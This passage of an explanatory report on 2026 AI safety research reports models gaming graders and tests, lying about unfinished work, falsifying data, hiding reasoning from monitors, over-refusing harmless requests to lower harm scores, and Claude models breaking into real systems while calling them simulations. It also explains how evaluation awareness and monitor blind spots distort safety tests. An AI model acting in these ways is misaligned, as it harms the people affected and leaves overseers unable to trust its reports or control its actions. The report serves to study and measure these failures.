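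The third route is the reward itself. Instructions always leave something open, so a model that correctly guesses what the grader checks will score higher than one that does not. Training then favours recognising graders, even though recognition is not scored directly. Selection can spread a habit only if some outputs already show it, as Soubki and colleagues confirmed in a small simulation. Models that have read about graders probably already produce some outputs that show this habit, so broader knowledge may supply the habit that the reward then strengthens. A training run would be evidence against this route if the model's behaviour became no more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader than to its beliefs about anyone else.

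### Measurements across model sizes and training stages

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) groups existing measurements of evaluation awareness by where their evidence comes from. Some researchers ask the model whether an interaction is a test. Others search its written reasoning for signs that it suspects one, or compare prompts from tests with prompts from real use. However, a model's answer to a direct question does not show whether it had recognised the test during the original task. Written reasoning misses any recognition that the model does not put into words, and the source of a prompt does not show whether the model took it for a test.

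Researchers can look for a model's unspoken recognition of tests with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They score the probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports scores above 0.7 in all six open-weight models examined, using each model's best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), by Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues, reports that the signal also grows predictably with model size. The knowledge route predicts this growth.

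One model, Gemma-3-27B, did not follow the trend. Its signal was strongest at the third layer, very close to the input, and Qwen-2.5-32B's was strongest at the second. Qwen models are known to have been exposed to some evaluation datasets earlier, and Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that training choices common to both families may explain the anomaly. A model that remembers a benchmark's questions can distinguish them from other text without recognizing that it is being tested, so the probes may partly be detecting familiarity with the wording.

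Evidence about training stages comes mostly from system cards, the reports companies publish about new models. Højmark and colleagues review several from Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments that were easy to cheat in differently from those that were hard to cheat in. This difference and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders both grew during training.

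When Anthropic then weakened Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is the most direct evidence for the reward route because it shows that representing the grader helped the model earn reward. It does not show how much the representation contributed to the model's overall gains.

### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and its leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents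 and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. For a coding feature f, they then measured

gap = R(grader wants f, leadership does not) − R(leadership wants f, grader does not),

where R is the share of answers that contain the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The opposing preference is needed because a model told only what the grader prefers might infer that users prefer the same thing, and follow that preference to help them. Højmark and colleagues put the preferences in training documents instead of the prompt, since a capable model might disbelieve a prompt that stated them or recognise it as a test.

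They applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. They set the grader against users and a fictional EU law, as well as leadership. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour was larger in the latest version than in the earliest for all three rivals. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, though they should also have widened if later versions had simply absorbed the documents better.

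The same method also worked on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, even though the work required it. The documents claimed either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
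|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of o3 was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty earned reward. A tester who studied only that condition would have concluded that further training had made o3 more trustworthy. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed the same widening difference.

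These results come from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the rise was smaller and the evidence mixed. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but on three of four evaluations it indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

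The method produced clearer results for models that Redwood Research had trained in environments that rewarded cheating. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training the same two base models to cheat on a wide range of coding tasks. The cheating only partly carried over to new settings, and the models sometimes ignored shortcuts that the researchers found obvious. A model may therefore become much more sensitive to graders without pursuing reward in every setting.

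It is also unclear why o3 sides with the grader. It might value reward for its own sake or use reward to protect some other goal, and *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* says of the motive that "we can't tell what it is". The usual way to find out would be to test whether the model is honest about its motives, but the post reports that almost any interaction with the late version sets off long reasoning about what the environment is really about.

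The experiment is stronger evidence about reward-seeking than about awareness. Højmark and colleagues gave the early and late versions the same information about the grader, so the difference shows that the late version acted on that information more, not that it knew more. The change inside Fable 5 is better evidence of growth in awareness. So is earlier work that Højmark and colleagues cite, in which o3's reasoning about graders became more common over the same run.

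### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general account of how such traits spread. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Arguments about these pressures have mostly been qualitative, and measuring them could help researchers compare rival explanations and identify which part of training to change. The framework predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

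Suppose a training run consists of 10,000 updates. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 10,000 times. If the company spreads the updates evenly over 1,000 environments, each local trick can be reinforced at most ten times. The habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so it can still be reinforced 10,000 times. Variety therefore favors the general habit by reducing how often each local trick is reinforced.

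The general habit may be very rare at the start, which gives the local tricks an advantage. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety can overcome this. The boundary between runs that end in reward-seeking and runs that do not is close to a straight line when the starting probability and the variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold fall in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

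Doing what the user intends also works across environments, and variety should favour it for the same reason. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what the developers meant. How often that happens depends on the quality of the environments, which a company can improve. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training may favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

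The prediction matters for automated loops because adding varied tasks is the usual remedy when a model learns a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues point out that this remedy may not work on a competent reward-seeker, because it earns as much reward as a well-intentioned model in each new environment. The o3 results do not test the prediction because they track one run rather than comparing runs with more and less variety.

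### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are hard to reconcile with the idea that training makes models steadily better at understanding their circumstances. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and a secret to find on another machine. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

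Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it reported a fourth incident and revised that account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards explanations that let them continue.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. The difference was smaller, at 66% and 31%, for an internal research model in another incident while it was deliberately testing whether the internet was real.

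Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence but did not use it. Some of the difference is excusable, because the copies had not read the false statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave a model that trusted its instructions a reason to doubt what it saw.

Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in one when they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that a website or application was not real. It was right each time that the site or application was not real, so training gave it no reason to doubt the assumption.

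Suppose 999 of every 1,000 similar situations in a model's experience were simulations. A clue that is 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation would still leave a 98% chance of a simulation. Three independent clues of that strength would raise the chance that the internet is real to 89%, and Mythos 5 received far more than three. But a perfect copy of the internet would produce all of these clues, so a model that suspects such a copy can't treat them as independent. The internal research model settled on this explanation, and in 75% of replays it concluded that it was in a simulation.

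A learned assumption does not explain everything Mythos 5 did. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. If a mistaken belief had been the only problem, changing the belief should have changed the actions. The model reliably gave up its original route only when an output included an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. It also admitted possible harm more often (27% compared with 13%) when a question came as a private note that operators would not read.

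Part of the problem seems to have been that reminders lost their effect over time. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company's website but treated the attack as authorised. More awareness of its surroundings would not have helped, but a clearer warning that it lacked authorisation did.

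The models were right that they were in a test, but two of them were wrong about the network they had reached. So evaluation awareness can be high while the rest of situational awareness is poor. Training only in simulations may widen this gap, because a model can do well by always assuming it is in one and gets no practice at noticing when it isn't. These errors count against the simple version of the agent-task route, since the models were among Anthropic's most capable agents and had spent hours exploring their surroundings.

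The bias does not seem to grow automatically with more training. On one family of computer tasks, the share of episodes in which Mythos 5 used simulation as an excuse fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. Another version was trained on additional alignment environments, some of which rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The newer Mythos 5.1 also acknowledged much more readily that the systems in the old transcripts were real. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning before the incidents, so it considers the improvement a side effect of other changes.

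### What awareness does to behavioural tests

Suppose a model acts harmfully in 10% of the difficult situations it believes are real and 1% of those it believes are tests. If it recognises one in five tests, testers will observe harm in 8.2% of cases. If a later version recognises nine in ten, they will observe harm in 1.9%. The later version will look more than four times as safe even though it behaves no better in real use.

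A loop that kept whichever version scored best on this safety test would reward recognising the test as much as behaving well, because the score doesn't show which of the two produced it. The loop would therefore select for evaluation awareness, which would no longer be entirely unscored.

The size and even the direction of the distortion are uncertain. In work cited in the 2026 paper on unspoken awareness, models that said they suspected a test often behaved more safely. In an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, also cited there, artificially changing a model's awareness of tests shifted its behaviour in different directions for different models. In Anthropic's incidents, awareness made behaviour worse, because believing that nothing was real seemed to make harmful acts more acceptable.

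When Anthropic recreated the incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. In all the harmful runs, the model expressed a correct belief that some part of the situation was fake. The rates may overstate the danger in real use, where such beliefs would more often be false, or understate it if a model would mistake real systems for fake ones, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's pre-release testing had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

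*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside organisation that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Further training does not reliably fix this problem. In an earlier experiment that Højmark and colleagues cite, training against deception carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model had been more aware of its graders.

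Testers can respond by making tests harder to distinguish from real use. Automated audits, in which one model probes another for bad behaviour, are often unrealistic. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded a small Claude model for conducting better audits. They did not optimise for realism separately, but the model's realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the 13.1 of the much larger Opus 4.6.

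## Honesty when it is benchmarked and when it is not

Agents in an automated research loop report on their own work, and the loop and the people who run it act on those reports. If an agent describes a failed experiment as a success, the loop may keep a useless change. This already happens in milder forms. Both models in Epoch AI's InnovationEval overstated their results. More honest agents would make the loop more reliable, but the loop will select for honesty only if a validator can tell an honest report from one that merely sounds convincing.

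### Honesty, accuracy, calibration and candour

Suppose a user asks two models for the capital of Australia, and both answer "Sydney". The first believes it, so its answer is inaccurate but honest. The second believes the capital is Canberra, but lies because the user has promised a $200 tip for a pleasing answer. A grader with an answer key marks both answers wrong and cannot tell that only the second model lied.

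A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. An overconfident model that accurately reports its confidence is honest but badly calibrated. Candour about one's own work means being honest about what one did, such as whether the tests ran or how many attempts failed before one succeeded. An agent may have extensive factual knowledge and still report tests that it never ran.

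*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used MASK, a benchmark that separates lies from mistakes. MASK establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. It counts a lie when the model contradicts its own belief, whether or not that belief is true. In the original MASK experiments, larger models were no more honest than smaller ones, and telling models to be honest raised honesty by roughly 9 to 12 percentage points. The method depends on identifying the belief correctly, since a model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would pass.

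### What a scoring rule teaches

Suppose a model is 30% sure of its best answer to a question. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. If wrong answers also score zero, guessing earns 0.3 points on average. If each wrong answer loses one point, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so "I don't know" scores better than guessing only when wrong answers are penalised.

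More generally, if an error costs c points, a guess made with confidence p earns

p − (1 − p)c,

which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays above 50% confidence. With a penalty of three points it pays above 75%, and with nine points above 90%.

A loop can select for bluffing even if nobody wants it to. Suppose two candidate models have the same knowledge, and each is 30% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions. If wrong answers aren't penalized, the model that always guesses scores about 30 and the model that always answers "I don't know" scores 0, so the loop keeps the model that guesses.

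Penalties can also be too large. If an error loses nine points, a model that is 80% sure scores best by not answering, even if the user would have wanted the answer. And a penalty changes a model's behaviour only through the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. A model that is right 30% of the time but estimates 60% will keep guessing when an error loses one point, at least until training corrects the estimate.

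Similar arithmetic applies to an agent whose work has failed. Suppose admitting the failure earns nothing. A false claim of success earns one point if the grader believes it and loses c points if the grader catches it, which happens with probability q. On average, lying then earns

(1 − q) − qc,

which is positive whenever q is below 1/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, lying pays if the grader misses more than half of the false claims. With a penalty of nine points, it pays only if the grader misses more than nine in ten. A heavy penalty can therefore make up for a weak grader, but if the grader never catches a false claim, lying pays however large the penalty is.

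### A loop aimed at honesty

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the most direct test so far of a research loop that scores honesty. They assigned teams of AI agents, which they call automated alignment researchers, to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models, one failure at a time. Four of the ten (deception, concealing uncertainty, sycophancy and hallucination) concern honesty or are closely related to it.

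| Failure | Behaviour that the benchmarks penalise | Model trained | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Saying under pressure what the model believes false | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
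| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful action for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling doubt | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
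| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Each run began with four agents surveying the literature. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. In each round, an agent consulted the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a training method and described it in a short paper. The agent had to finish the paper before it saw any results, so it could not change its reasons to fit them. A monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator scored it. Nine of the ten teams tried more than 150 methods.

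Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. Closing 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks gives an overall score of 43%. Making no progress on one of them gives zero, whatever the other gains, so an agent could not win by specialising in the easiest benchmark.

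The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. With samples of 200 to 300 questions, this check caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, including the method for deception. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are hard to explain by chance alone. The methods may have achieved some of the gain in honesty by making the model less useful.

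The winning method for deception trained the small model on its own answers. The agent recorded the model's replies to neutral questions, then trained it to give the same answers under pressure. This training alone might teach the model to contradict or ignore anything a user added, so the agent also paired prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. It trained the model to accept the true statement and correct the false one.

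### How far the gains carried over

For each failure, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reserved one benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

They then ran automated audits with a tool called Petri. Each audit lasted one, three or five turns, and a judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure and at almost every audit length.

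For deception, however, the improvement was much smaller in the audits than on the benchmarks. The winning method closed 82% of the benchmark gap, but in three-turn audits it lowered the average score only from 7.5 to 5.7, which is 28% of the possible improvement. The winning method for prompt injection closed 79% of its benchmark gap and lowered its audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the possible improvement. These results show that a large benchmark gain can correspond to a modest change in open-ended conversation. They do not prove that honesty generalises less well than resistance to hidden instructions, because the two teams trained different models.

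Later optimisation also did little to improve audit scores. A deception method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 in the audits, about the same as the winner. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest that the benchmarks may have provided no further useful signal, the small models may have been close to their limits, or the audit score may still have been improving, but too slowly for a comparison of four methods to detect.

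Results were worse when a team optimised only one benchmark. One team closed 70.9% of the gap on a single test of prompt injection. Its method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related test and widened it by 11.9% on another, though it carried over to a third. Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three larger teams, each scored on a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their average change on the others was close to zero. Two of the benchmarks also rewarded refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

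The main study is limited by its small target models, which had between two and seven billion parameters, or weights. Two further experiments partly address this. In one, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. In the other, another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. On a measure that combined all ten behaviours, the best accepted methods scored 21.6% on the smaller model and 38.7% on the larger. The agents working on the smaller model also found a method that scored 48.0%, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. This was at least one reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. Refusing more requests reduces harmful behaviour without making the model better at the task, just as staying silent reduces errors.

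The other experiment was closer to what an AI company would do. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap on an audit of all ten failures, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit, so the result does not show that its solution nearly matched Anthropic's training in other respects. The early version had also received some training on alignment-related data beforehand.

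### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 AI safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience. Each researcher had published on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

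The human ideas did badly in absolute terms. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved every benchmark. But the researchers could not test their ideas and revise them based on the scores, while the agents could do so repeatedly. With even five experiments, an expert might have fixed an idea that failed on one benchmark.

The agents' score was also the best of about 150, so luck inflated it. With a typical random error of three points per measurement, luck alone could add about eight. The held-out benchmarks are better evidence that the methods worked, but they do not make the comparison with the researchers fairer.

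Another comparison suggests that the agents' advantage came from this feedback. Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to answer the same way under pressure as without it. The starting idea seems to matter little when a loop can test and improve it many times.

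Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a monitor to search the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating by the agents and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and one agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer of their proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the 39 became a winning method. The true rate may be higher, since the monitor could count only the cheating it recognised. The researchers also note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

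### False reports in the system cards

System cards show how honest commercial models are about their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows that GPT-5.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4 but less candid. In the kind of conversation where users had flagged errors, each of GPT-5.5's factual claims was 23% more likely to be correct than a claim by GPT-5.4. But when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

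GPT-5.5 showed no deceptive actions on Apollo's other tests of this kind, so the problem was narrow. OpenAI does not give a cause, but it may be that most programming tasks in training can be solved, which would give a model little practice at admitting that a task is impossible.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks chosen to elicit misreporting. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra, for example by falsely claiming to have verified something. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. In a simulated research project run by Apollo, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs whose instructions explained the harm inaccurate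 data would do. When asked follow-up questions after falsifying labels, however, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

Anthropic's models improved on a similar test, which asked them to summarise a coding session with failed tests and missing features. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that reviewed the company's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that the older Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 6.0% for Mythos 5, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a "design decision" than to point it out. A grader looking for plainly false statements could easily miss that.

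None of these comparisons isolates the effect of measuring honesty. OpenAI changed many parts of Astra's training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so Astra's improvement cannot be traced to any one change. A new version also does not necessarily improve on the last, since OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment results.

It is also unclear how much of Astra's improvement would appear outside a test. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misbehaviour little evidence for or against the model's alignment.

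OpenAI has better evidence from a simulation based on 54,218 tasks that its staff gave to coding agents. A monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 19.5% of Sol's responses and 13.6% of Astra's, and flags for deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that fell. More serious flags fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra. They fell by about as much when OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model voiced a suspicion of being tested, so voiced suspicion does not explain the drop.

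But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the decline in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This is less of a concern in the tests with a broken tool, because a tester can check the final message against a known fact without reading the reasoning.

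### Lies that graders can and cannot catch

These results may mean that honesty is neglected only until someone benchmarks it. A team of agents closed most of the benchmark gap on deception within two days, and false reports became much rarer in tests that the companies now publish. But benchmarks may remove only the lies that graders can already detect, leaving the dangerous ones.

The results so far fit both views, because the tests mostly use claims that are easy to check. Apollo knew that its programming task was impossible, and OpenAI knew that the search tool was unavailable. A grader with that knowledge should catch nearly every false claim, so even a small penalty makes lying a losing strategy. The optimist is probably right about claims of this kind, which include much of what an agent reports, such as whether a program runs or a file exists.

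A grader can check far less in other reports. Suppose an agent runs an experiment ten times, and its report describes eight runs accurately but omits the two that contradicted its hypothesis. Every sentence is true, but the report hides a reason for doubt. A grader who sees only the report cannot catch this, so no penalty would discourage it. A grader with complete logs could, but only by noticing that two runs are missing from the report and working out why.

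Training a model not to tell the lies that graders catch might still reduce the ones they miss. A model trained to stand by its beliefs under many kinds of pressure could become more truthful in general. The gains on held-out benchmarks offer some support for this, but less than they seem to, because Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose held-out benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the ones the agents optimised, in a new setting. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, and a method that fixes one may not fix the other. The weaker result for deception in the audits is also evidence against easy transfer. A reward-seeking model could also learn to be honest only where it expects to be checked.

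In a more direct experiment, researchers could train a model with a grader that sees only final reports, then have a second grader compare the model's later reports with full logs. If omissions became rarer along with plain falsehoods, honesty would have spread beyond what the training could detect. If only plain falsehoods declined, honesty would have improved only where the first grader could detect lapses, as the pessimist expects.

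Some kinds of honesty would be harder to improve than others even with a perfect grader. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only in work that lasts for days, where slow validation would limit the loop's progress. If each trial took three days, five agents working in parallel would need three months to try 150 methods.

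## Oversight skills and automated safety research

If an agent leaves two failed runs out of its report, nobody will notice unless someone compares the report with the logs. As agents do more of the research, another AI system often has to make that comparison. A loop that neglected oversight skills would therefore produce more and more work that nobody could check properly.

"Better oversight" can mean AI that is good at checking other AI's work, AI that is good at safety research, or models whose own reasoning an observer can follow. Checking is the easiest of these for a loop to score, because testers can plant the flaws. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) multiplies the share of misbehaviour that a monitor flags by the share of acceptable behaviour that it lets through. A monitor that flags 80% of sabotage and passes 99% of harmless work scores 0.79, while one that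 flags everything scores 0. OpenAI has published the scoring code and most of the test sets (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so other companies' loops could use them.

A monitor with a good score may still leave people with many false alarms to review. If 10 of an agent's 100,000 actions are harmful, the monitor that scores 0.79 will catch about 8 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

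An automated research loop can score only some parts of safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed in August 2026 that agents can reduce a known failure, such as sycophancy, on a set of benchmarks. But no benchmark can show whether a new model is safe to release.

A model's monitorability is how well an observer can tell from its reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. Guan and colleagues' score can measure this too, if testers keep the monitor fixed and change the model. But there is no reason to include such a score in a loop designed to improve capability, and evidence from late 2026 suggests that monitorability declines as models become more capable.

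### An alignment problem with a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) is the clearest demonstration that a loop can do safety research. It gave a team of AI agents an open problem that resembles supervising AI systems smarter than people. A small "teacher" model labels examples, and a larger "student" model learns from those labels, including the mistakes. The agents had to find a way to train the student to outperform its teacher.

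Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels instead of the teacher's. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 75% of the time has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the two.

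Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on a dataset of chat replies, where the student had to predict which of two replies people preferred. The agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum. They never saw the correct labels. They sent predictions to a server, which returned the PGR.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because two people working eight-hour days would have put in only about 112 hours, and they were tuning existing methods rather than looking for new ones. But an agent cost $22 an hour, so a company could easily afford the extra hours.

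Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and recovered 0.68 of the gap. Another kept only the examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped similar texts internally, and recovered 0.75. Wen and colleagues found a few of the ideas "alien", but understanding and verifying the methods took them far less time than inventing them would have.

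The agents were less good at exploring a variety of ideas. When all nine started without guidance, they soon converged on a few. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that they still reached almost three times the human PGR. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction made the results much better, while prescribing a fixed workflow made them worse.

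### Moving the method elsewhere

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the best methods to data from other fields, allowing only the settings to change. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging mathematical answers and 0.47, still about twice the human result, in judging computer code. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. That method relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

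In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' methods improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it their most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat data. The trial therefore provides no evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out enough of what Sonnet 4 already knew, and they tried only one simple way to do it.

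The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so the student could do without the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. They could also extract a correct label from the server by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and comparing the scores. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

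Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. But methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder test questions the researchers had set aside, so an ordinary held-out test would not have exposed them. Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

This experiment also differs from the problem it stands for because it has correct labels, which are needed to calculate the PGR, both to score the student and to find the ceiling. If people one day supervise systems that know more than they do, they will lack those labels for the questions that matter most. A loop can develop a method on problems with known answers, but someone must judge whether the method will work on problems without them. The mixed results on code and the failed production trial show that this is hard to judge even when the settings are fairly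 similar.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic hopes a sufficiently general method would also help with designing evaluations, by letting researchers train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as scoping a research project.

### From test results to a verdict on safety

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that a series of such successes would add up to a reliable judgment of safety. They consider a plan in which today's agents help people assess the next generation of agents. If the assessment is reassuring, the company deploys that generation, which then helps assess the one after it.

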